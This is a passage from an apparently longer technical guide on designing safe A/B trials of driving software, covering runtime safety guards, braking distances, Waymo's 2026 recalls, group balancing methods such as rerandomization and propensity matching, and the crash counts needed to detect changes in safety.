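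Waymo calls the checker independent, but *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) shows that the foundation model that generates paths also produces signals for validating them. If the model fails to recognize a traffic cone, it may plan a path through the cone and also omit the cone from those signals. Waymo doesn't explain how much the checker relies on these signals.

This matters for an A/B test because retraining a shared model could change the driving and the checking at once. A carmaker should use the same version of the checker in both groups and give it at least one source of obstacle data that the update doesn't change. Otherwise, the checker in a treatment car might block fewer paths only because it has become worse at detecting problems.

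### Calculating a safe distance

A distance rule replaces judgement with a formula. A well-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. If the car behind keeps a constant speed until it starts to brake, the minimum gap is:

d = v₁t + v₁²/(2b₁) − v₂²/(2b₂)

Here v₁ is the speed of the car behind and v₂ that of the car in front. The car behind takes time t to respond and then brakes at rate b₁, while the car in front brakes at rate b₂. If both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), with t = 0.5 seconds, b₁ = 6 metres per second squared (m/s²) and b₂ = 8 m/s², the gap must be at least 25.5 metres. If the car behind can brake at only 5 m/s², the gap must be at least 36 metres.

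The formula is therefore only as reliable as its assumptions about tyres, brakes and other drivers. The gap can also become too short through no fault of the car behind, for example when another vehicle cuts in. If the guard then brakes fully, it may endanger following traffic.

A car must also detect an obstacle early enough to use the rule. Bansal and colleagues' lidar method guarantees detection of an obstacle of height y at distance x if y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If k is 0.01 and b is 0.1 metres, the method guarantees detection of an object 50 centimetres high up to 40 metres away, but of one 30 centimetres high only up to 20 metres away. A car that takes 0.4 seconds to respond and brakes at 6 m/s² can then stop in time for the taller object from about 70 km/h and for the shorter one from about 48 km/h. The engineers must choose the smallest object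 the guard has to protect against, and that choice determines the trial's speed limit.

### When the guard brakes too late

Suppose a car is travelling at 72 km/h (20 metres per second) towards a broken-down van that the trial software has missed. The guard's designers assumed a dry road and braking at 8 m/s², so the car would need 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. They added a margin of 5 metres, so the guard brakes when the van is 30 metres away.

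On the day, the car comes within 30 metres just after a sensor reading. The next reading arrives 0.1 seconds later, when the car has travelled 2 metres. The guard's calculation and the build-up of pressure in the brakes take another 0.3 seconds, or 6 metres. Full braking starts with 22 metres left. The road is wet, so the car slows at only 6 m/s² and would need 33 metres to stop. It hits the van at:

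v = √(20² − 2 × 6 × 22) ≈ 11.7 metres per second, or 42 km/h

Even on a dry road, the vehicle would hit the van at 25 km/h, because the delays use up 8 metres and the margin is only 5. To stop on a wet road with the same margin, the guard would have to brake 46 metres before the van.

An earlier trigger causes more false alarms. If the trial software had detected the van and planned to steer around it 40 metres away, the guard would brake unnecessarily, perhaps with another car close behind. Engineers can reduce this problem by making the trigger depend on speed and road conditions, or by having the guard brake gently at first.

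### Restricting roads and speeds

A carmaker can also limit a trial to conditions in which mistakes do less harm. *Sim2Real-AD* used a speed limit of 15 km/h. At that speed, a car with the delay and wet-road braking in the last example stops in about 3 metres. But a car that slow would be a hazard on most public roads.

Restrictions on roads and weather work better when the car can enforce them without relying on the trial software's perception. A map shows whether a road is a motorway, but the car may have to detect whether roadworks have closed a lane or a flood is too deep to cross. Waymo's recalls in 2026 show how restrictions that depend on detection can fail. The recalls concerned released software, but a trial with the same restrictions would face the same problem.

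On April 20, an empty Waymo car detected potentially impassable floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit and slowed down but kept going. That day Waymo excluded more places and weather conditions from its service through weather controls and map changes, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). These restrictions were apparently not enough. About two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta and three Texas cities because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas, SFist (2026) reported.

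Waymo twice restricted motorway driving after its cars drove into roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases in Phoenix in April in which Waymo cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Some had failed to recognize the roadworks or had prioritized avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted motorway driving again, updated the software and began to resume motorway driving on June 25.

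Cars entered closed lanes eight more times from October 1 to November 6, and three times on November 9, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). California then banned Waymo's cars from its motorways, and Waymo stopped using motorways across the United States. The company said the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

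The path checker evidently didn't prevent these incidents either, although the published accounts don't explain why. A ban on all motorways is much cruder than a rule to avoid closed lanes, but a car can follow it with only a map. A carmaker should start a trial with such restrictions and loosen them only when it has evidence that the trial software recognizes the exceptions.

### Relying on a safety driver

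A safety driver can notice problems that no rule covers, such as a police officer's confused hand signals. But a person takes time to react and can't know what the software is about to do.

In the example of the broken-down van, a car that brakes gently, at 3 m/s², must start braking 67 metres before the van. A safety driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² must notice the problem at least 63 metres away. That leaves the driver 4 metres, or about 0.2 seconds, to see that the software has failed to brake. In practice, a careful driver takes over earlier, before knowing whether the software would have made a mistake.

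An inattentive driver may not take over at all. In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Trial designers should keep automatic guards active even with a trained person at the wheel. Owners need these guards more than trained drivers do, because they have no training and may have used the previous version for months without a problem.

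Human supervision also limits what the trial can show. Waymo argues in *10 AI Lessons* that people may unconsciously smooth over unfamiliar situations, so a system's weaknesses show only when it drives alone. Waymo has an interest in this argument, since some rivals are trying to turn driver assistance into driverless cars, but the problem is real. If a safety driver always takes over before roadworks, the trial produces no evidence about how the software handles them.

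### Counting interventions as results

An effective guard can make a dangerous model look as safe as a good one. In simulations by Bansal and colleagues, the faulty network hit the obstacle in its lane in every run without the guard and in none with it. Comparing collisions between guarded cars would therefore not reveal the fault.

Small corrections can hide a problem too. Nesti and colleagues doubled the speed that the rover's neural network could request. The rover began to weave along the corridor, but it still reached the end without an emergency stop because the guard repeatedly limited its speed. Only the difference between the requested and actual speeds showed how much the guard was correcting the network. A car should record such corrections as well as full takeovers.

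Suppose the control and treatment cars each drive a million kilometres with the same guard. Neither group has a collision, but the guard prevents 40 in the control group and 160 in the treatment group. If the guard normally acts too late once in every 100 times, expected crashes per million kilometres are about 0.4 with the old model and 1.6 with the new one. The treatment group would still have about a one-in-five chance of having no crash in that distance, so engineers can detect the difference much sooner by counting interventions than by counting crashes.

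But more interventions don't always mean worse driving. A model that passes parked cars a little more closely may trigger the guard more often without being likely to hit anything. Engineers therefore have to review the interventions, ideally without knowing which version was driving, and estimate in simulation what would have happened without them. For each one, the log should contain:

- the software version and the manoeuvre it requested
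- what the guard or the safety driver did instead
- the speed, and the distance to the hazard
- whether the fallback worked, and how long it drove afterwards

The trial also needs a rule for counting repeated interventions. Jäger and colleagues note that some guards cause chattering, in which control switches rapidly back and forth. Twenty switches within three seconds, for example, should count as one dangerous situation. The kilometres that the fallback drives after a takeover should not count as evidence of how well the trial software drives, but the car should stay in the treatment group because the takeover resulted from using the new version.

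The carmaker also has to decide whether to keep the guard in the cars after the trial. If the guard stays, the trial's collision figures apply to the software and guard that customers will use together, and the interventions show how much the software depends on the guard. If the carmaker plans to remove the guard or make it less strict, those figures no longer apply, and every justified intervention is a possible crash after release.

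## Choosing the vehicles and comparing the groups

Intervention counts can show that a new driving model is worse only if the treatment and control cars would have had about the same number of interventions with the same model. If the treatment cars do more city driving, their guards will act more often whichever model is driving. With only a few dozen cars, random assignment often produces groups that differ, so the team has to balance the groups better before the trial or correct for their differences afterwards.

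### Why small random groups differ

Suppose a team has 28 cars, ten of which belong to motorway commuters, and randomly puts 14 in each of two groups. There is a 24% chance that one group gets at least seven of the ten commuters. If the commuters' cars use 30 watt-hours per kilometre (Wh/km) more than the others, a seven-three split makes the groups' averages differ by about 8.6 Wh/km before the software changes. That is more than the 5 Wh/km saving in Liu's battery example, so the imbalance could hide a real saving of that size or create a false one.

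Commuting is only one of many characteristics that could differ. Morgan and Rubin (2012), in *Rerandomization to improve covariate balance in experiments*, calculate that two random groups have a 1 − 0.95ᵏ chance of differing significantly, at the usual 5% level, in at least one of k unrelated characteristics. For ten characteristics, that is 40%. Larger groups reduce chance differences but don't remove the problem, because the team can then detect smaller effects, including those produced by a small imbalance. According to *Size matters?*, Microsoft's search engine Bing used to draw new groups for one in four of its experiments.

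### Drawing the groups again

If only one characteristic matters, the team can randomize separately within each type of car, for example by randomly assigning five of the ten commuter cars to each group. This soon becomes impractical as characteristics are added, because six characteristics, each rated high or low, produce 64 combinations, more than the number of cars.

Morgan and Rubin recommend rerandomization instead. The team sets a standard for how similar the groups must be, draws random groups, and keeps drawing until a pair of groups meets the standard. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

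M = dᵀ Σ⁻¹ d

Here d lists the differences between the groups' averages, and Σ describes how much those differences vary, individually and together, under random assignment. A gap that would rarely arise by chance therefore adds heavily to M. If trip length and average speed usually rise together, gaps in the same direction on both don't count as two separate problems. Ribeiro Junior and Branson (2025) report in *Does Rerandomization Help Beyond Covariate Adjustment?* that researchers commonly accept only the most balanced 1% or 0.1% of possible draws.

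The team has to set the standard before it draws, because otherwise someone could keep drawing until the groups favour the new software. The standard also has to leave enough acceptable splits for the choice to remain random, and Morgan and Rubin suggest at least 1,000. With 28 cars there are about 40 million ways to assign half of them to the treatment group, so a 0.1% standard leaves about 40,000. With 16 cars there are 12,870, and the same standard would leave 13. The groups should be equal in size, since discarding draws can bias the estimate in a small trial with unequal groups.

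Analysts can also correct for remaining differences after the trial. In simulations by Ribeiro Junior and Branson, rerandomization improved precision even with this correction, particularly in small samples. It also brought the results of different methods of analysis closer together, which leaves analysts less room to pick the method that gives the result they want.

### The propensity score

The Volvo researchers behind *Size matters?* used a method that reduces all the characteristics to one number per car, the propensity score. *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups* defines it as the probability that a unit receives the treatment, given its measured characteristics. Analysts usually estimate it by logistic regression:

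e(x) = exp(β₀ + β·x) / (1 + exp(β₀ + β·x))

In this formula, x is a list of a car's characteristics, β contains a weight for each of them, and β₀ is a constant. The regression finds the values of β₀ and β that best predict which cars are in the treatment group.

Suppose the only characteristic is the percentage of driving done on motorways, with β₀ = −2 and β = 0.04. A car that does 75% of its driving on motorways has a score of 0.73, and a car that does 25% has a score of 0.27. If the team assigned the cars by a fair draw, every car's true probability was 0.5. The uneven scores show that chance put more of the cars with a high share of motorway driving in the treatment group. If motorway driving had been the same in both groups, the regression could not have used it to distinguish them, and every score would be close to 0.5.

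Groups of cars with the same true score have similar distributions of every characteristic in the formula. Two individual cars with the same score can still be quite different, and the score contains no information about anything the team didn't measure.

### Balance Match Weighted

Xu and Kalbfleisch (2013), in *Repeated Randomization and Matching in Multi-Arm Trials*, describe the method, called Balance Match Weighted, which they had introduced for medical trials with few participants. The Volvo version works as follows:

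1. Choose characteristics that predict the outcome.
2. Randomly split the cars into two equal groups.
3. Estimate each car's propensity score for this split.
4. Pair each treatment car with a control car that has a similar score, and add up the differences within the pairs.
5. Record the total, then repeat steps 2 to 4 many times.
6. Use the split with the smallest total.

In the original method, one participant can have several partners, and researchers can leave participants out. The Volvo team put every car in exactly one pair because trial cars are expensive to run.

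The team tried it on 28 electrified cars of one model in western Sweden. The new software was meant to save energy by predicting the car's route. All the cars ran the old version for twenty weeks, and the team recorded more than 13,000 trips and 205,000 km. The team used these data to choose six characteristics that correlated with the outcome, and engineers who knew the software confirmed the choice. The team then drew 1,000 splits, but the total hardly improved after about 500.

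The chosen groups of 14 cars were fairly similar. When each characteristic was scaled from 0 (the lowest value in the fleet) to 1 (the highest), the group averages differed by at most 0.05, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. But judging by how each characteristic correlated with the outcome, five of the six remaining differences would make the new software look slightly better.

The treatment group then ran the new software for two weeks. Its outcome was 0.180 lower than the control group's on the same kind of scale. If the lowest and highest values had been 150 and 250 Wh/km, that would be a saving of 18 Wh/km. Comparing the treatment cars with their own earlier results gave a smaller effect, −0.134. The researchers also report that the standard deviation was 37.87% lower with the matched groups than with the before-and-after comparison.

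The paper presents the larger effect as an advantage of matching, but a larger estimate isn't necessarily closer to the truth. A change in the weather could have raised energy use in all the cars, which would hide part of the saving in a before-and-after comparison. Some of the difference could also come from the remaining imbalance or from chance. The paper gives no confidence interval for the effect, so readers can't tell how much could be due to chance. It also doesn't report how an ordinary random split would have performed.

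### Finding out what chance could do

The team could have calculated an interval with a randomization test, which Xu and Kalbfleisch describe. If the new software made no difference to any car, each car would have had the same result in either group. So a computer can keep the results fixed and repeat the whole procedure thousands of times, including the search for the best of 1,000 splits. If only 2% of the repetitions produce a difference as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

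To get a 95% confidence interval, the analyst assumes another effect, say −0.10, subtracts it from the treatment cars' results and reruns the test. The interval contains every assumed effect that the test doesn't reject at the 5% level.

Xu and Kalbfleisch simulated trials in which the effect was as large as the random noise in the results. The test detected the effect in 79% of trials that used Balance Match Weighted and 64% of trials that used a single random split. A simpler method, which chose the split with the smallest Mahalanobis distance, reached 84%. Xu and Kalbfleisch still see an advantage in pairing, because it should work better when the relationship between a characteristic and the outcome is curved rather than straight.

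An ordinary t-test is too strict after repeated draws. In the same simulations, it gave a false alarm in 2.9% of matched trials instead of the intended 5%, and it missed more real effects. This may do little harm when a carmaker wants to prove an energy saving, but in a safety trial it would take longer to show that a new driving model is dangerous.

### Comparing 38 cars with 1,100

The trial that Liu and colleagues described in 2021 did not assign cars to groups at random. The researchers compared 38 leased hybrids used by employees, which had the new energy software, with 1,100 cars running the old version. This design is attractive because a carmaker often has data from far more cars than it can update. Over five months, the researchers collected 421,881 drive cycles, each lasting from when the driver switched the car on to when they switched it off.

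The employees made fewer but longer trips than the other drivers, at a higher average speed. On average, 12% of the trips in the employees' cars ended with a nearly empty battery, compared with 26% in the other cars. Any of these differences could affect fuel consumption, so the researchers estimated propensity scores from 14 characteristics, including temperature and trailer use.

The researchers used a Bayesian logistic regression. It starts with a range of plausible values for each weight in the model and uses the data to narrow that range, so it shows how uncertain each car's score is. Before matching, the average score was 0.063 for the treatment cars and 0.032 for the control cars. They then selected 38 control cars in two ways. Nearest-neighbour matching chose the control car whose score was closest to each treatment car's. Calliper matching accepted a control car if its score was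 within 0.05 of a treatment car's. Both selections had an average score of about 0.063, so by this measure they matched the treatment group equally well.

| Control cars used | Their average fuel consumption (scaled) | Estimated effect of the new software |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,100, unmatched | 0.391 | −0.037 |
| 38 from nearest-neighbour matching | 0.391 | −0.036 |
| 38 from calliper matching | 0.379 | −0.024 |

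The choice of matching method changed the estimate by a third, even with the same data and propensity scores. With only 38 control cars, a few can make that much difference. Replacing three of them with cars that use one standard deviation more fuel would raise their average by about 0.012, which is the whole gap between the two methods. Nearest-neighbour matching gave almost the same estimate as no matching, so readers can't tell whether the groups' different driving habits distorted the comparison.

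The paper gives no interval for these effects either, but its standard deviations are enough to calculate a rough one. If the selected control cars varied as much as all 1,100 did, the margin of error for 38 pairs is about ±0.06. The interval for the calliper estimate then runs from a saving of about 0.09 to an increase of about 0.04, and the interval for the nearest-neighbour estimate also includes zero. The trial achieved its purpose of showing that the method can run on real fleet data, but it did not show that the software saved fuel.

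### Three methods for trials without random groups

*Bayesian causal inference in automotive software engineering and online evaluation* (Liu, Mattos and colleagues, 2022) presents Bayesian matching as one of three methods for carmakers that can't randomize. The paper illustrates matching with the same 38 hybrids and adds two more cases.

One case concerned software that warms or cools an electric car's battery while the car is still plugged in. The weather affects this so much that a before-and-after comparison would be misleading. The researchers used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the control group's change from the treatment group's change:

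effect = (treatment after − treatment before) − (control after − control before)

The study covered 176 cars and 616,212 km in August and September 2021. Average energy use rose from 190.45 to 204.36 Wh/km in the treatment group and from 205.30 to 218.93 Wh/km in the control group. The two increases were almost equal, so nearly all of the treatment group's increase would probably have happened anyway. Without a control group, a before-and-after comparison would have suggested that the software added almost 14 Wh/km. Subtracting the control group's increase leaves an effect of 13.91 − 13.63 = +0.28 Wh/km. The paper prints this result as −0.280, which would be a saving, but its averages give a small increase. With either sign, the effect is less than 0.2% of the cars' energy use.

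Difference-in-differences allows the groups to start at different levels, but it assumes that they would have changed by the same amount without the new software. The researchers checked this by plotting the groups' averages, which rose together before the update. The weather still gives some reason for doubt, because the average temperature recorded by the treatment cars fell further than it did for the control cars. Owners in colder areas might have used more energy in September with any software.

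The last case used regression discontinuity, which suits software that turns on at a threshold. In 50 plug-in hybrids, the software saved battery charge for later when it predicted a trip longer than the electric range of about 60 km. Trips of 59 and 61 km should otherwise need similar amounts of fuel, so a sudden change at 60 km would be the software's effect. The researchers fitted a line on each side of the threshold and found a drop in fuel consumption of about 1.2, in units they withheld for confidentiality.

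This estimate applies only to trips of around 60 km, and it assumes that nothing else changes at that distance. But 60 km is also roughly where the battery runs out and the engine has to take over. The researchers reduced this problem by using only trips that had drained the battery. They could not check for the same drop in cars without the software, because they had none.

Liu and colleagues say that a carmaker should randomize whenever it can, and a trial of driving software needs randomization more than any of their cases does.

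### Unmeasured differences

Liu's thesis names machine-learned driving software only as future work, but the methods' assumptions are clear enough to test against a trial of it.

All matching assumes that the team has measured everything that affects both the outcome and a car's chance of being in the treatment group. A car's own sensors record most of what affects fuel consumption, but not most of what affects driving safety. Some drivers take over early and others wait to see what the car will do, and the most patient ones may be the first to volunteer for a new version. If a carmaker gives the new model to these volunteers and matches them with other owners by mileage and speed, the treatment cars will have fewer takeovers even if the model is no better.

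Random assignment balances patience and every other unmeasured trait on average. Xu and Kalbfleisch point out that Balance Match Weighted keeps this advantage because each participant is equally likely to end up in either group. A carmaker should therefore use matching to improve a random split, not to replace it. If it has already released a version without random groups, a matched comparison may reveal a large problem but can't establish that the version is safe.

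The carmaker also needs to balance the groups on characteristics that predict trouble in the active trial. During the silent stage, each car can record how often the new model would have chosen a dangerous path on its owner's usual roads. Together with the old model's past interventions, this should be a much better predictor than mileage. Before the trial starts, the team can run the old model in both groups for a few weeks. If the intervention rates already differ by more than chance would explain, something is wrong with the split or the measurements.

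### Who drives, and where

When family members shared a car, *Size matters?* couldn't tell who was driving, but it expected little effect because the energy software didn't interact with the driver. With driver assistance, a parent may watch the road closely while a teenage child checks messages. If the child drives more during the trial than before it, the car's record gets worse for a reason unrelated to the software. The paper recommends assigning drivers rather than cars to groups when software interacts with the user. For a driving model, this would make a shared car behave differently for each member of the household, and someone might end up supervising the wrong version. Keeping one version in each car is safer, and the trial can record which driver profile is active if the owners agree.

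The Volvo trials involved employees. Splitting employees at random gives a fair comparison between two groups of employees, but an update that is harmless when they drive could be dangerous for a less attentive customer. If the update does well with employees, the team should start a customer trial and compare random groups again.

Season is easier to control for. Both groups should drive during the same weeks, and each town should have cars from both, so that a snowfall affects the two groups equally.

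Roads are harder to account for, because a new driving model can change where people use it. In the following example, the new model needs 20% fewer interventions on every type of road. Drivers like it, so they start using it in town.

| | Motorway | Town | Interventions per 10,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 9 in 9,000 km | 10 in 1,000 km | 19 |
| New model | 4 in 5,000 km | 40 in 5,000 km | 44 |

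Overall, the new model appears more than twice as bad as the old one. Comparing the models separately by road type only partly corrects this, because drivers may also have started using the new model on harder streets. Matching the groups by their town driving during the trial would have the same weakness, since the software changed that driving. The team should balance the groups using only data from before the trial.

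The trial should also compare the groups' crashes and near-collisions over all the kilometres each car drives, whether the system is on or off. Drivers' choices about when to use the system don't bias this comparison, because the cars are randomly assigned and all their driving is counted. The comparison measures how receiving the new version affects safety, and the figures for each type of road help to explain the effect.

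### Drivers who respond to the software

In *On the Use of Causal Graphical Models for Designing Experiments*, Mattos and Liu (2022) describe a similar problem with climate-control software at Volvo Cars. The new version was designed to use less energy, but it could lead people to operate the heating or cooling differently and so use more energy. They call the designed saving the direct effect and the change in energy use from people's changed behaviour the indirect effect. An A/B test measures the two effects combined.

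To separate them, the Volvo team draws a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows connect each cause to its effects. Engineers who know the system review the arrows, and the team checks them against existing data. The graph shows which characteristics the analysis must account for. In the climate example, estimating the total effect required accounting only for the vehicle variant, while estimating the direct effect also required accounting for the city and the temperature. If the effects are additive, subtracting the direct effect from the total gives the indirect effect. These estimates depend on a correct graph, which Mattos and Liu acknowledge may be impossible to find.

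The indirect effect can determine whether an update is safe. Suppose the new model itself causes 10 fewer near-collisions per 100,000 km, but it drives so smoothly that drivers look away more often, which adds 6. The total improvement is then 4. If the inattention added 12, the update would make the roads more dangerous, with 2 more near-collisions per 100,000 km than before. A release team should base its decision on the total effect. Engineers can use the direct effect to judge whether to fix the model or the driver-monitoring system.

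### Cars that affect one another

One car's software can affect another car's results in traffic, but in a small trial the treatment cars do little harm to the control cars because they rarely meet. If a carmaker's vehicles make up 5% of traffic and 1% of them run the new model, one car in 2,000 on the road is a treatment car.

The harm is mostly to vehicles outside the trial, so counting only damage to the trial cars would miss most of it. The team should also use the cars' rear and side cameras to count how often other people have to brake hard or swerve.

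A small trial can also miss problems that arise when two cars running the new model meet. They might face each other at a narrow stretch of road, each waiting for the other to go first. In the example, a treatment car meets another treatment car in 0.05% of its encounters, and a full release raises this 100-fold to 5%. Simulation with several copies of the model can expose such a deadlock before the release.

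The carmaker could measure it on real roads by giving the new driving model to all its cars in some towns and to none in others. But the trial would then compare towns rather than cars, and a dozen towns differ from each other even more than 28 cars of the same make and model. Xu and Kalbfleisch developed their method for this kind of trial, in which whole institutions receive a treatment. In their example, with 24 hospitals in four groups, the total distance between matched hospitals was 4.65 in the first random draw and 1.80 in the best of 100. A town-wide trial also exposes more people to the new driving model at once, so it should come only after a small trial has gone well.

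### Switching the same car between versions

A car can also serve as its own control group if it switches between the old and new versions over time, a design called a switchback experiment. Because the team compares each car with itself, permanent differences between cars and their owners matter much less. If the team randomly chooses which version runs each week, neither version gets better weather on average, as one might in a before-and-after comparison.

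*Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) found that such designs are particularly useful when some units are far larger than others. Its evidence comes from online shopping, but vehicle fleets have the same problem. A taxi may cover ten times the distance of a family car, so a chance imbalance in the number of taxis in each group can dominate the result. The imbalance matters much less if every taxi spends some weeks with each version.

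The main difficulty is carryover, where an earlier version still affects the results after the switch. A driver frightened by the new model may stay alert for days after the old one returns. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) describes the trade-off. Frequent switching keeps the two versions balanced over time, while longer periods let the effects of the previous version fade. The team can also leave out data from the first few days after each switch.

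Carryover is a particular problem when drivers' habits change slowly. In the example with 10 fewer near-collisions from the model and 6 more from inattention, suppose the inattention appears only in the week after a driver has used the new model, whichever version is running by then. If the version is chosen at random each week, about half the weeks with each version follow a week with the new one. Inattention therefore adds equally to the near-collisions under both versions, and the comparison shows an improvement of 10. After a permanent release, every week follows a week with the new model, and the real improvement is 4.

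Engineers can detect this by comparing weeks that follow a new-model week with weeks that follow an old-model week. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026) includes a one-period delay like this among its possible assumptions. If the inattention takes months to develop, the team needs two randomly assigned groups that each keep one version for that long.

Frequent switching between versions is also hazardous when a person supervises the car. A driver who has learned that the car slows for a certain bend may not react in time when the other version doesn't. Trained test drivers can prepare for each version, but customers' cars should change versions rarely and with clear notice.

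Driverless taxis suit the design better because the passengers don't supervise the driving and the company controls every car. The company can also switch all its taxis in a town to the other version at once, so the two versions never share the road. Ten towns over eight weeks would provide 80 town-weeks to compare, but these would provide less information than 80 separate towns because weeks in the same town resemble each other.

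## How much driving it takes to detect a change in safety

Matched groups make a comparison fair, but a team can't compare crash rates until enough crashes have happened. Crashes are so rare that a small fleet may need decades, far longer than any software version stays in use. If the new version is dangerous, people also get hurt while the team collects evidence. Before the trial, a carmaker therefore has to work out how large a change in the crash rate would have to be for the team to detect it, and how much harm the carmaker would accept during the trial.

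### What a crash-free trial rules out

Suppose the treatment cars drive 3 million km without an injury crash. If the new version's true rate were one per million km, the expected number would be three, and the chance of having none would be e⁻³, or about 5%. The team can therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, any rate above one per million km. For any other distance driven without an injury crash, the 95% upper limit on the rate is three divided by the distance.

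A small trial can miss a high rate of injury crashes. The 50 company cars in the energy trial drove about 18,000 km a week in total, so half of them would cover 90,000 km in ten weeks. Even if none of that half had an injury crash, the true rate could still be as high as one per 30,000 km, or about one every two years for a typical owner.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to deaths. The United States then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show that their death rate was no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's driverless cars had covered almost as many miles by June 2026, but with many software versions, so the total is weak evidence of how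 safe any one version is.

### How many crashes a comparison needs

Two equally safe versions driven the same distance will rarely have the same number of crashes, so the team needs enough crashes to distinguish a real difference from chance.

Let m be the expected number of crashes in the control group and r the rate ratio, so that the treatment group expects rm crashes. Crash counts roughly follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare and independent events. The square root of such a count has a standard deviation of about ½, however large the count is. The required number then follows in three steps:

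1. The expected difference between the two square roots is √(rm) − √m, or √m(√r − 1).
2. Each square root has a variance of ¼, so their difference has a variance of ½ and a standard deviation of √½.
3. A two-sided test at the 5% level requires a difference of 1.96 standard deviations. To pass that mark 80% of the time, the expected difference must be another 0.84 standard deviations larger, or 2.80 in all.

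Setting √m(√r − 1) equal to 2.80 × √½ gives:

m = 3.92 / (√r − 1)²

| True effect of the new version | Control crashes needed | Treatment crashes needed | Extra crashes caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples the rate | 7 | 22 | 15 |
| Doubles the rate | 23 | 46 | 23 |
| Raises it by 50% | 78 | 116 | 39 |
| Raises it by 20% | 430 | 516 | 86 |
| Raises it by 10% | 1,650 | 1,810 | 165 |

Suppose the old version has one injury crash per million km. To detect a doubling of that rate, each group has to drive about 23 million km. If the 50 company cars are split evenly, each group drives 9,000 km a week, so the test takes about 49 years.

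An inconclusive result is also weak evidence of safety. If each group had 23 crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the rate ratio would run from about 0.56 to 1.78, so the new version's crash rate could still be up to 78% higher. Kalra and Paddock mention a non-inferiority test, which checks whether a system is worse by more than an agreed margin. This suits a software update, but a narrow margin requires a lot of data. To rule out a rise of more than 10% when the versions are equally safe, a team would need roughly 1,700 crashes in each group.

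### The harm done before detection

The formula for m doesn't include the crash rate. If serious injuries are a hundred times rarer than minor ones, the trial takes a hundred times as long, but a version that doubles their rate still causes about 23 extra serious injuries before the test is likely to detect it. Smaller increases cause more extra crashes in total, because the cars have to drive much further before the test is likely to detect the change. A version that raises the crash rate by 10% causes about 165 extra crashes in that time.

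A much larger control group roughly halves the number of extra crashes that happen before the team can detect a change. The team then knows the old version's crash rate almost exactly, and only the treatment group's count is uncertain. The team can detect a doubling of the crash rate after about 23 crashes in the treatment group, 11 or 12 more than the old version would have had. This favours giving a new driving model to a few per cent of the fleet instead of half.

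Even so, the crash figures from a trial of that kind may not reveal a drop in safety. In the earlier example, where 5,000 of a carmaker's 500,000 cars run a retrained model for two months, a 20% rise in injury crashes means 12 in the trial cars instead of ten. A test has less than a one in ten chance of detecting this. Raising the chance to 80% would take about three and a half years, with 43 extra injury crashes in that time.

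### What current crash rates imply

One crash per million km is a round number, so a team planning a real trial should replace it with a measured rate. Waymo publishes the most detailed figures. Its release of September 24, 2026 covers 271.3 million driverless miles (437 million km) through June.

Waymo compares its cars with human-driven passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding motorways. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because dense parts of a city have more crashes. The human figures come from police records, and Waymo raises the injury crash figure to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Waymo's figures include crashes that were someone else's fault.

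The table converts both rates to kilometres and applies the formula. The last two columns show how long a trial split evenly between two versions would take to detect a doubling of the rate. They assume that the old version has the human rate in the 50 company cars and Waymo's rate in Waymo's fleet. The weekly distance for Waymo's fleet is its average for spring 2026, about 6.3 million km.

| Outcome | Human drivers, per million km | Waymo, per million km | 50 company cars | Waymo's whole fleet |
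|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 2.3 | 0.42 | 21 years | 4 months |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.0 | 0.18 | 49 years | 9 months |
| Serious injury or death | 0.13 | 0.007 | 370 years | 20 years |

The last Waymo rate is based on about three crashes, so it is very uncertain. The general pattern is still clear, and as Kalra and Paddock pointed out in 2016, the safer cars become, the harder it is to measure a change in their safety. If the 50 company cars were as safe as Waymo's, detecting a doubling of injury crashes would take 117 years instead of 21.

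Independent research also finds that Waymo crashes much less often than human drivers, though the size of the gap depends on which crashes researchers count. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It reviewed the crash reports and counted only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the overall rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher.

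Which human drivers Waymo is compared with matters less in the insurance data. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars, many of which have driver assistance. A carmaker should still plan with the rate for its own new cars, since using the average for all cars on the road would lead it to underestimate the trial's length.

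### Why Waymo's record doesn't compare versions

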